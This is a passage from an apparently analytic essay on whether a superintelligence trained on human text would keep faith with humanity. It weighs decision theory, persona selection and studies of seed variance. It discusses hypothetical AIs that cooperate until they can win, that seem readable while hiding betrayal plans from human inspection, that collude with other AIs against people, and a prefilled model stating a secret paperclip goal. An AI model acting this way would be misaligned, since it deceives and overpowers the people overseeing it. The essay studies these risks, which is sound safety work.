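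Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit shows that training favors some type of function, but not whether schemers are of that type. Carlsmith noted that if training favors simple functions, a schemer might have a very simple goal.

His question applies equally to the rivals of the human function. The test's addition problems came from the same range as the training problems, so the network's success is weak evidence about how a model would make a choice unlike any in its training. Belrose and Pope say it is an open question which patterns in a model's training data will become more influential in different kinds of out-of-distribution situations. They have shown that the rivals can be numerous without having much weight, but not that their weight is in fact small.

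*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, states that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The dispute is then about whether we have such a reason.

Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. An AI that cooperates until it is sure it can win has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues. If those cues are also subtle to the network, this tendency makes it less likely to learn such a rule. But adding one sentence saying that nobody can intervene may greatly change how a model represents the situation, even though it barely changes the text. People also react sharply to sentences like that.

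### What predicting millions of authors requires

We need more than a bias toward simplicity to infer what a model learns from human text. The compression argument adds the claim that human rules of thumb are a compact way to predict what people write.

Predicting text and compressing it are closely related. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one half can encode that word in 1 bit, and one that gives it a probability of one quarter needs 2 bits. By minimizing the average of −log P, pretraining therefore minimizes the average length of the encoded text. The model has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are pieces of text to learn from, so it can't memorize most of them and has to find patterns that recur.

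Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe how one author treats other people. Describing a million authors separately would take 10 billion bits. If the authors share most of their habits, the model could store the common part once, in 10,000 bits, and add 100 bits for each author's peculiarities. That would take about 100 million bits, one hundredth as many. These numbers are made up, but the saving grows with the number of authors and with how much they have in common.

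Fairness and reciprocity are good candidates for the common part. People appeal to them in divorce rulings, strike leaflets, complaints about a roommate and reports of playground fights. A model that keeps track of who contributed what, and who let whom down, can use the same rule to predict all of these. Because the rule isn't tied to any one subject, the model can also apply it to a case no one has written about.

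Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, note in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some grasp of how to multiply. To continue a story, it has to keep track of the characters' beliefs and desires. In their example, a model that has had only pretraining completes a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants the same job. He gives her a lukewarm reference.

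To write this scene, the model has to know what David owes Linda and that people sometimes put themselves first. Writers agree most about what counts as fair, but how far they act on it varies from person to person and with what they can get away with. The best compression of human conduct would include that variation and the conditions under which people stop cooperating. So the compression argument gives us good reason to expect a model to understand reciprocity in new situations, but less reason to expect it to reciprocate.

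### New cases and familiar features

Whether a situation is new to a model also depends on how the model represents it. A request from miners on a moon of Saturn for their share of the ice may appear nowhere in the training data, but it may activate nearly the same features as any partner's request for an agreed share. (A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to something recognizable, such as secrecy or the French language.) If the model's choice depends on those features, the case is hardly new to the model.

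There is evidence that assistants reuse features that represent human traits. Marks and colleagues cite earlier research that found features for flattery, secrecy and sarcasm that are active when people in ordinary text show these traits. Artificially strengthening the features made the assistant show the same traits. Most features survive post-training, and one study found that fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to find, which would make the reuse look more complete than it is.

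An AI that could overpower humanity might likewise represent its position in familiar terms, recognizing that people trust it, that it has made them promises, and that they would suffer if it broke those promises. It would presumably also recognize that nobody can stop it, which is familiar from accounts of tyrants and stories like that of Gyges. A defender of this view can reasonably say that the model has seen each of these features before, though not the combination. But its decision depends on how it weighs them against each other.

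If different minds tend to arrive at the same features, we have more reason to think that a superintelligence would sort situations as we do. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if one learns from text and another from images. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, and suggest that it happens because the networks all approach the same statistical model of reality.

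*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. It treats brain activity as another reflection of the same reality, so whatever makes models converge should also bring them closer to brains. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity between models. One kind of test finds each item's nearest neighbors inside each of two models and counts how many neighbors the models share. Other tests compare the whole arrangement of items at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) argues that model size and combining scores from many layers can inflate the results. Gröger and colleagues estimated the inflation by shuffling the items and measuring the similarity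 that remained by chance.

After this correction, the rise in overall similarity with model size largely disappeared, but larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that they did not agree more about how far apart those neighbors were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, responded that the correction can remove the overall trend when researchers apply it to the highest score among many layers. They consider it still an open question whether models converge overall.

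The defender probably needs only agreement about neighbors. A model that places a broken treaty close to a broken promise can apply what it has learned about promises to treaties, however it measures the distance between them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to a different step, the inference from similar representations to a single underlying reality. It allows a more modest reading, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. That reading is also enough for the defender, because a language model's observations come largely from people writing.

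A greater difficulty is that models can represent a problem similarly but process it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their representations were most similar in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. Similarity was also highest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained networks had a similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so some of the similarity came from the networks' design rather than from what they had learned about the world.

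The paper compares this to mammals, which process the first stages of vision in similar ways but have very different systems for planning and deciding. It shows that evidence about shared representations doesn't cover the stage at which a model makes a decision. The paper tested reasoning problems, not choices about cooperation, so models may still agree about betrayal.

### Models that play characters

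In the influential 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that GPT is a simulator, and that the people and things in the text it produces are its simulacra. Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly discussed three other kinds of AI, as Astral Codex Ten explains: agents that pursue goals on their own, genies that follow orders, and oracles that answer questions. The laws of physics apply to both a rock and an animal looking for food, but the laws themselves have no goals. Similarly, GPT can produce the words of a character with goals without having those goals.

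On this view, an assistant's behavior depends on which character the model is playing, and it isn't clear what it means to ask how the model itself would decide.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends this idea to post-training. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, developers can predict how a training example will change the Assistant by asking what sort of character would respond that way. Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly much more widely.

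In an example unrelated to misbehavior, researchers trained a model on many descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German, but on no examples of its answers. When they later told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German. This makes sense if the model had learned a fact about Pangolin and then played the character accordingly.

Another study found a direction in several models' internal activity along which the Assistant lies close to helpful, professional human characters. The same direction exists before post-training, so post-training does not seem to create the Assistant from nothing. Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant along this direction can make the model respond as if it were not an AI.

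Marks and colleagues also use a version of the simplicity argument to explain why we should expect this. A pretrained model can already simulate agents with many different goals, and adapting one of them is easier than building a new agent from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. This is important to the defender's case because a critic can no longer dismiss everything after pretraining as foreign to human text. If the account is right, post-training mostly adapts what the model learned from human text, and we can predict what an AI will do in a new situation by asking what its character would do.

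But the characters need not be human. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal. The model then wrote that its goal was making paperclips, a standard example of what a dangerous AI might want. Its post-training probably didn't teach it that goal. As the defender would expect, the model applied something from its training data to a new situation, but it drew on a story about machines.

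Some of the features that make the decisive choices unusual raise the same problem. Marks and colleagues say that few characters in fiction coordinate with many copies of themselves or are comfortable with being turned off. They recommend that developers write such characters into the training data. If developers do, the AI's behavior in these cases will depend more on what those developers wrote than on habits shared by millions of authors.

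The three researchers are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains. At one extreme, an alien agent is only playing the Assistant and could stop in a sufficiently unusual situation. At the other, the network is like an operating system with no aims of its own, and every goal belongs to a character running on it. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has.

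They illustrate the last possibility with two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both fit the training equally well. But if a user asked about the Olympics and also who won an election in 2023, the lying Alice could answer the second part and Bob could not. So even if we are certain that a model always plays a character, we may not be able to tell from its training which one it will play next.

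One experiment counts against the view that a model is still a pure predictor after post-training. Researchers wrote a message in which the user tosses a coin to choose the assistant's task, with heads for a harmless probability problem and tails for a program to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, continuing the user's message rather than replying to it, gave heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Over many variants, the same model before post-training typically gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's traits may have come to affect everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. The first explanation fits the persona account better, but the experiment doesn't establish which is right.

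Networks can also learn to pursue goals without any human example, since some have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to learn something similar. They say the persona account did not seem to become less accurate in 2025, when post-training grew considerably, but they consider it plausible that it will in the future. A superintelligence would probably have had far more post-training than any model they studied.

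### Whether the simplest fit is a human one

The reply still has to show that the simple function a network learns is the human one. In the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the networks with the strong simplicity bias most often settled on a function simpler than the one they were supposed to learn. It fit all 64 training cases but got some of the others wrong. Human decisions come from evolved instincts, local customs and personal history, so the function that describes them is unlikely to be the simplest one that fits what people have written. The simplicity bias would then favor simpler alternatives to the human function, even though it works against strange and complicated ones.

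More data helps with this problem. As the networks were trained on more cases, the functions that still fit the data came closer to the target in complexity, and language models are trained on trillions of pieces of text. But more text of the same kind can't rule out a function that matches human behavior except when an AI has complete power over people.

The meaning of "simple" also matters. According to a University of Oxford commentary on the same research, there are many versions of Occam's razor. Belrose and Pope point out that if "simple" means having a short description, and the language used gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then calling a hypothesis simple only repeats that it is likely. And as with grue, what seems natural to us may not be simple for a neural network.

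"The human function" is also a problematic candidate because human text comes from people who decide differently, so no single person's decision function could predict all of it. A general predictor that can imitate any of them fits the text much better. This is close to Yudkowsky's point that predicting people differs from being one, but the predictor needn't think in an inhuman way. It could use human heuristics to work out what each person would do without being disposed to act on those heuristics itself.

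If we ignore other ways of matching, s is then the probability that the system acts by playing a humanlike character in the case at hand, multiplied by the probability that this character decides as people would. If both probabilities are 0.9, s is 0.81. If the second is only 0.5, s is 0.45, which is too low for a selfish player in Christiano's game to rely on. The evidence for simplicity bias and reused features mostly supports a high first probability. The second depends on which character post-training selects, and human text includes plenty of characters who would decide as people do and plenty who would not.

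Developers try to select an unusually good character for the Assistant. If they succeed, it might treat people well whatever they did, even if they had betrayed it. That would be good for humanity, but it would make C zero.

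## The view that resemblance would not secure cooperation

Both sides of the dispute over human text ask whether an AI would give the same answer as people. Some people think that giving the same answer wouldn't be enough to secure cooperation. An AI that doesn't care about our welfare has a reason to cooperate only if our choice depends on its choice, and its answers could match people's without any such dependence.

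### Agreement and dependence

In one of Soares's examples, your opponent in the prisoner's dilemma is a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock's move matches yours if you cooperate, but it stays the same if you defect, so C is zero and an agent that follows logical decision theory defects. In Christiano's game, defecting against the rock cuts the agent's risk of death from 1% to zero.

Now suppose the opponent cooperates 60% of the time if you do and never if you don't. This opponent matches a cooperator much less often than the rock does, but C is 0.6. Your risk is 1.8% if you cooperate and 2% if you defect, so you have a selfish reason to cooperate that you didn't have with the rock.

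Soares accepts that cooperating with rocks is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose 10% of your opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with rocks. With Christiano's payoffs, you face a 1% risk in every game if you always cooperate. If you defect against rocks, you face no risk from them, but everyone else defects against you, so your average risk is 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%. Cooperating with rocks is worthwhile here as long as they make up less than half of your opponents. Soares doubts that the real universe is like this. He expects few powerful agents to punish an AI for exploiting its makers, and he doubts that those few could offer it enough to make up for what it would give away.

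The two previous arguments each led to an estimate of s, the probability that the AI's decision function matches ours. To get from s to C, we need to assume something about what the AI does when its function differs from ours. The simplest assumption is that it then cooperates with a fixed probability b, whatever people do. This gives

P(AI cooperates | people cooperate) = s + (1 − s)b

P(AI cooperates | people defect) = (1 − s)b

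C = s + (1 − s)b − (1 − s)b = s.

Because b cancels out, a general tendency to cooperate adds nothing to C. It makes the AI safer to deal with but gives a selfish person no reason to cooperate in return.

If s is 0.2, as in the critics' illustration, C is well below the threshold of 0.5. With b at one half, a selfish person faces a 1.8% risk by cooperating and a 1.2% risk by defecting. If s is 0.91, as in the defenders' illustration, the risk is 1.09% from cooperating and 1.91% from defecting, so cooperating is clearly safer. The defenders would therefore be right if the derivation described the real situation. But it treats people and the AI as facing the same decision without knowing each other's choice, and a superintelligence would choose after we did.

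### What the AI already knows

Suppose you have a twin who grew up in another country, and you both order from the same menu. Your order is some evidence about your twin's, but once you have seen your twin's receipt, your order adds no further evidence. Statisticians say that the receipt screens off the correlation.

By the time a superintelligence decides how to treat people, it will probably know whether they built it, released it and kept their promises to it. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that people cooperated, and it considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect. Then the probability that people cooperated if it cooperates and the probability that they cooperated if it defects must average 0.999. Neither can be more than 1, so neither can be less than 0.998, and C is at most 0.002 from the AI's point of view.

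An AI that cooperated only because of the correlation would therefore stop cooperating. This doesn't apply to an AI that acts from human habits without calculating C. But even if that AI has the same decision function as we do, it faces a different situation. We choose before we know what the AI will do, whereas the AI chooses after we have committed and can no longer retaliate. To predict its choice, we would have to know what people do in its position, and some people who make an agreement in good faith break it once the other side has done its part.

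The problem is a general one for evidential decision theory. As Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, points out, people who use this theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned, so information can cost them power. He adds that we have no formalized decision theory that learning can't harm. (ECL, short for evidential cooperation in large worlds, is a later name for Oesterheld's argument about cooperating with distant civilizations.)

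An AI could avoid the problem by being updateless, which means following the policy that looked best before it learned the facts. It would know that people had cooperated but choose as if that were still uncertain. This resembles Oesterheld's hope that a rational AI would commit early to cooperating. Christiano expects the effective correlation to be larger, perhaps much larger, for updateless agents.

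It is unclear how far back such an agent should go in setting aside what it knows. Christiano has asked whether he should reason from what he knew in 2011, from a point where he was mostly ignorant of his own values, or even from one where he didn't know basic arithmetic. A commenter on Soares's post placed most of their hope for decision theory in going all the way back, because an AI that reasoned as if it didn't know which agent it would turn out to be might have a reason to look after all the agents it could have been. The commenter admitted this could be crazy. Someone sympathetic to the idea replied that an AI wouldn't need to reason this way to take over the world, so people would have to select for such reasoning from the start.

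### Why C may be very small

The correlation between players' choices may be weak even before they learn how others play. In Christiano's game, the players have little in common except that each has left everyday life to spend a day deciding how nice to be to an alien. Christiano also points out that once players have watched other people play, they learn much less about others from their own choices. This seems especially relevant to language models, which learn from far more human decisions than any person could witness, because a model that already predicts people well can learn less about them from its own choice.

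Reciprocity could make up for a low C. Christiano measures it by R, how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if you do, because they predicted your choice. With C at 0.2, kindness and reciprocity together would have to add more than 0.3.

Christiano doubts that R is large for players with our present abilities. One commenter objected that he could predict quite well which of his friends would cooperate. Christiano replied that a prediction depends not just on your upcoming choice but also on your past behavior and the predictor's experience with similar people. Your friend may correctly predict that you will cooperate because you always have, but R is zero if your friend would have made the same prediction had you been about to defect.

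Another commenter questioned whether correlation and reciprocity are separate. People may have inherited a tendency to be kind because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for similar reasons. They also rely on habits learned from dealing with many other people, and these habits contain an implicit prediction that the next person will be similar. On this view, we should break a decision into evolved drives, learned habits, abstract reasoning and explicit predictions, and ask how each part relates to the other player's choice.

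This is promising for those who trust resemblance, because learned habits are what a model is most likely to get from human text. But Christiano thought it still mattered whether Alice's choice is correlated with Bob's because they are similar or because she is more likely to cooperate if she expects him to. He also pointed out that meeting kind people doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to be kind. The explanation must include something more, such as that those people were kind only under certain conditions, so their descendants learned to be kind under the same conditions.

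A language model could learn such conditions too. If it learned from human text that people repay trust when they expect to meet again, its behavior would depend on whether it expected another meeting. Following this human habit would lead it to stop cooperating once it no longer needed us.

### Soares on bargaining with an AI

Soares argues that an AI with other goals gains by cooperating with us only if our decision to release it was sensitive to whether it would cooperate. He starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box is better on average when

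1,000,000a > 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000,

which means that a must be greater than 0.5005. Even a slight dependence is enough, because the possible gain is a thousand times the cost. But if the predictor fills the box whatever it expects you to do, the same agent takes both boxes.

Soares applies this to an AI that wants only paperclips. Suppose its makers don't really understand its mind but guess there is a 50% chance that it would give them half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which they may prefer to their chances with the next AI, so they release it. They would also have released an AI that looked the same to them but planned to betray them. The AI therefore gets released whether or not it plans to share, and it gets twice as many paperclips if it keeps everything.

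Suppose the makers release an AI with probability h if it would honor the bargain and t if it would break it. An AI that would give up half the universe can expect a share of h/2, while one that would give up nothing can expect t. An AI therefore does better by honoring the bargain only if the makers' judgment is good enough that h is more than twice t. If they release 90% of the AIs that would honor it, for example, they must release fewer than 45% of those that would break it.

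People would have to do this by understanding the AI, since a dishonest AI can make any argument an honest one can. Soares accepts that an honest AI would have a reason to make its thinking easy for humans to read. But an AI gains even more by seeming readable while planning to betray them. It could hide a password in a part of its mind that humans don't understand, and cooperate only with agents that can find it. Other superintelligences would find the password, but humans would not, so the AI would betray them.

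He also thinks that anyone able to verify the bargain could probably use the same understanding to build an AI that treats people well unconditionally. In practice, he expects people to release the AI because a competitor is close behind, which is a reason that doesn't depend on what the AI will later do.

A defender might answer that people could rely on the AI's resemblance to them instead of inspecting it. If the AI decides as people do, their own willingness to keep the bargain is evidence that it will too, which could give them a reason to trust it. But after its release, the AI would consider whether people would have kept it locked up if it had been going to betray them. If they released it because of a competitor, they would have released it anyway, however human its thinking is.

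The argument is weaker against small gifts. If the AI gives up only a fraction f of the universe, honoring the bargain is the better choice when t is less than (1 − f)h. If the gift is one millionth of the universe, people would have to release honest AIs only very slightly more often than dishonest ones. Soares considers a single star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. He thinks a superintelligence could become so sure that people had looked in the wrong place that even this gift wouldn't be worth making. That would require about as much confidence as ruling out 80 heads in a row from a fair coin.

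Soares argues that what matters is whether people could tell what a particular AI is planning. The AI knows its own plans, so it would ask this rather than whether humans approve of friendly AIs more often than unfriendly ones, which they probably do.

One commenter accepted this reasoning for large shares but thought an AI was still somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. That could be generous in absolute terms, but the commenter warned that the AI might first kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict with humanity.

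### Whether reasoning leads everyone to the same choice

Some people hope that sufficiently capable agents will arrive at the same decision theory whatever their training, much as mathematicians in different countries can find the same proof. If so, humans and the AI would work out the decisive choice from the same principles, even if it were unlike anything in human text.

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* describes how this could work for agents in very different positions. Each agent looks for a joint policy, which is a set of instructions for everyone. All the agents should expect to do better by following it than by simply pursuing their own goals, and it should divide the gains fairly. This reasoning includes nothing about anyone's particular situation, so an agent who adopts it may have good evidence that others will too.

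In one of his examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If Bob's part is to send $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1 and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, which are both about $0.17.

Finnveden derives a general condition for such deals when at least one side can adjust how much it gives. Call each player's leverage the amount the other gains for every unit the player gives up. A deal that benefits both exists if

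(Alice's C) × (Bob's C) × (Alice's leverage) × (Bob's leverage) > 1.

In Christiano's game, each player has a leverage of 2. If both players have the same value of C, it must be greater than 0.5, as before. But if C is 0.91 for humans and 0.002 for an AI that already knows what the humans did, the product of the leverages must be more than about 550. The product is only 4 in Christiano's game, but it might be large enough if a small part of the AI's resources would be enough to save humanity.

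Agents that converge on a decision theory could still fail to agree on a deal. Alice gains on average if Bob sends more than $2, and Bob gains if he sends less than $2.50. If she insists on $2.40 and he insists on $2.10, both lose, even though they share a decision theory. *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game* distinguishes agreeing to cooperate from agreeing on terms, and states that we have no strong reason to expect advanced AIs to come to bargain in sufficiently similar ways.

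Agents who reason alike may also cooperate at someone else's expense. In another of Finnveden's examples, two players each have a button that gives the other $3 but costs the player who presses it $1 and a third player $1. If both press, each of them gains $2 and the third player loses $2. The third player also has a button, which costs $1 to press and gives $1 to each of the others. If all three press, the group gains $3 in total. That isn't enough to give the first two the $4 they can get between them without leaving the third worse off. Two AIs might be like the first two players, with humanity as the third.

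Soares's rock is the greater problem for people who hope that reasoning will protect us. An AI could agree with us completely about decision theory and use it to conclude that our choice didn't depend on its own. It would then defect, which would be the correct choice under the theory we share.

### Values and correlation

The hope for convergence also depends on an agent's goals having little effect on how it makes this kind of decision. DiGiovanni (2025) disputes this in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which it is plausible that an agent's choices correlate much more closely with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. He doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and probably of advanced superintelligences as well.

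An AI that shares our values will probably treat us well out of kindness. We would need correlation to protect us from an AI with different values, but if he is right, those differences make the correlation weak.

Finnveden is less certain. The argument for cooperating is much the same whatever someone's values are, so one person's accepting it should be evidence that people with other values will accept it too. But a choice may mainly be evidence about what especially similar agents will choose, and sharing values may be part of being similar. He guesses that his decisions provide at least 10% as much evidence about humans with different values as about humans who share his.

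He is more doubtful about misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose values are very different from what their makers intended. He thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about theirs than about the decisions of evolved aliens, because the AIs' minds and the decisions they face probably differ more from ours. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give a random AI's values more than half the weight we give our own.

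A low C is less of an obstacle if the universe contains a great many agents of each kind. In that case, what matters in Finnveden's analysis is how strongly an agent's choice is correlated with the other kind relative to its own kind. Suppose AIs that want paperclips can make six staples for the cost of one paperclip, while AIs that want staples can make either at the same cost. For two isolated agents with a C of 0.1, the product in the deal condition is only 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06. But if C is 0.2 between agents of the same kind, the large-universe version gives

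(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5,

and a deal is possible. If DiGiovanni is right that values matter a great deal, the numerator might be much smaller. With a C of 0.02 between the two kinds, the result would be 0.06 again.

The ratio could also favor AIs. Finnveden notes that if few humans but many AIs use evidential decision theory, a human who uses it might have more influence over the average AI than over the average human. But the AIs would also doubt that they could influence humans who don't use it, so he still expects the combined ratio to be less than 1.

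Even a successful deal with distant agents would give an AI a reason to spare humanity only if some of those agents cared specifically about preserving civilizations like ours and preferred that to other things the AI could do for them.

### Whether there is a fact about C

All these estimates assume that some value of C is correct. Martín Soto, who has written about how superintelligences might coordinate, argues that there may be no correct value. C compares what the other player does if I cooperate with what they do if I defect, but I will do only one of these, so my belief about the other case will never be tested.

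He imagines two agents, Alice and Bob, who can read each other's programs but can't fully predict what those programs will do. Alice considers making a commitment that might lead to cooperation. Using her rules of thumb, she predicts that Bob would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob, using his own rules of thumb, concludes that he would have reciprocated. They miss a deal that would have been good for them, and neither learns that anything was wrong with their reasoning. Talking might not help, because Alice's promise is just another output of her program, and Bob has to judge what it implies about her behavior in cases that haven't happened.

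Soto doesn't think this makes every estimate equally good. Agents use the same rules of thumb for cases that do happen, and they can discard rules that predict badly. The belief that a near-copy will do what I do has survived a lot of this testing. He is mildly optimistic that powerful agents would end up with similar enough rules. He puts the chance that superintelligences fail to coordinate for this reason at about 20%, assuming that coordinating is all they want.

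Agents could get more feedback by occasionally choosing at random. Alice might then cooperate by chance and discover that Bob reciprocates. Soto points out that a random choice could also destroy cooperation that was already working, and people could hardly test their beliefs about a superintelligence by occasionally betraying it.

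## Whether systems that agree in training agree elsewhere

Researchers can train smaller networks repeatedly on the same data and check whether they still agree on inputs unlike anything in that data. Nobody can run the direct test, which would be to train the same superintelligence a hundred times and count how often it betrays people. Critics of the inference claim that many different functions fit the training data and each have a meaningful chance of being learned. If so, networks that match on familiar inputs should often differ on new ones. They should mostly agree on new inputs too if training strongly favors one function.

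Two networks with the same design and the same data have far more in common with each other than either has with a person. So disagreement between them is a serious warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that either would agree with us.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of the same pretrained model, Google's early language model BERT, and fine-tuned (further trained) each one to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order in which they saw the examples and in the random starting values of a small final layer that turned BERT's output into an answer.

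Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentences of the same kind as the training examples. Pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average, and all 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 test examples wrong.

The researchers then tried sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, so that "The nurse thanked the pilot" would imply "The pilot thanked the nurse". The copies' accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66%. Because only two answers were possible, the worst and best copies must have disagreed on about two thirds of the pairs.

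Performance was reasonably consistent across copies in five of the six categories of test sentences. On one type of passive sentence, no copy scored above 4%. The average on the nurse-and-pilot type was 19%, well below the 50% that guessing would give, so most copies leaned toward the shortcut. The training examples led the copies to agree on several questions about grammar, sometimes on the wrong answer, and to differ on one.

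The copies differed in ways people can understand. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), one group used grammar and the other treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Later researchers found that the two groups' weights also lay in separate regions of good settings.

McCoy and colleagues point out that people show the opposite pattern, since children hear very different sentences and still arrive at similar grammars. The researchers suggest giving networks stronger inductive biases or training data with more kinds of sentences. Developers have since trained language models on vastly more data, which helps with grammar but helps much less with a choice that no one has faced.

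### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same problem in image recognition, medicine and language. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other data.

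The paper distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which a model learns a misleading pattern from its training data. For example, a model for diagnosing skin cancer learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. We would expect identically trained models to share that mistake. When training is underspecified, mistakes vary from one run to the next. This matters for cooperation because two systems that share a mistake still make matching choices, unlike systems whose mistakes are unrelated.

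In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They varied only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run. The classifiers were about 75.9% accurate on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on ObjectNet, which shows many of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. For the kinds of object in both collections, two classifiers disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures. Their average scores on ObjectNet were still almost identical, so most of the disagreement could not have been detected from the scores alone.

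Copies of a larger model trained on more data disagreed less. Two copies disagreed on 9.4% of the ImageNet pictures and 25.3% of the ObjectNet pictures. Disagreement on the unfamiliar pictures was about half that of the smaller model, but it was 2.7 times as high as on familiar pictures, compared with 2.1 times for the smaller model. The comparison also overstates the benefit of size, because all copies of the larger model started from one pretrained model.

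The medical results were similar. Two models for detecting eye disease were almost equally well calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched their results to about the same degree, on the four camera types in their training data. Their calibration differed clearly on a fifth type. In the language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues repeated BERT's pretraining as well as its fine-tuning, and found that the pretraining seed also affected which shortcuts a model relied on, including gender stereotypes.

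### Different procedures for one function

Networks can also give the same answer to every input and still compute it differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, where 50 + 20 is 11. Some networks placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles, as on a clock face. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and determined which slice it fell in, as if the circle were a pizza. Both methods gave perfect accuracy. Which one a network learned depended on its width and on the strength of its attention mechanism, which controls how much each input affects the processing of the others.

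Both procedures solve all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible problems, so they can't disagree on any of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that different procedures eventually give different answers.

One experiment hints at how they might disagree, though. The networks normally combined several circles. When the researchers reduced a Pizza network to a single circle, it failed when the two numbers were nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint then lies close to the center of the circle and the right slice is hard to identify. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the numbers. In the complete Pizza network, the other circles compensated for this weakness, but someone who knew the procedure could have predicted where it would appear.

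*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers in a different way, and the correct answer is the one that no group rules out. Whether two networks "reason alike" therefore depends on how much detail we consider. In the reduced networks, the details determined which answers went wrong, so a match at the abstract level may not be enough to support the inference.

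### What has changed with larger models

The language models in these early studies were tiny compared with current ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models that differ only in their seed disagree about the probability of the next word. During training, the models first became more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models recovered their agreement faster, and the smaller ones never did. Agreement was more reliable for common words and grammatical words such as "of" than for rare words and words that carry more of the content, so scale helps least where the model has seen the fewest examples.

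Evidence from test scores is mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three versions of a model with 3 billion parameters had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 but differed by 1.6 points on a grammar test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly between seeds, while their ability to predict text was relatively stable. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined humanlike biases in judgment, which are closer to decisions than test scores are. Across three seeds with the same fine-tuning data, these biases varied moderately in strength, and somewhat more than scores on a general knowledge test.

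Most of this material is familiar to the models. And systems with similar average scores can still disagree about many individual cases, as the ObjectNet results show.

### Copying behavior without copying generalization

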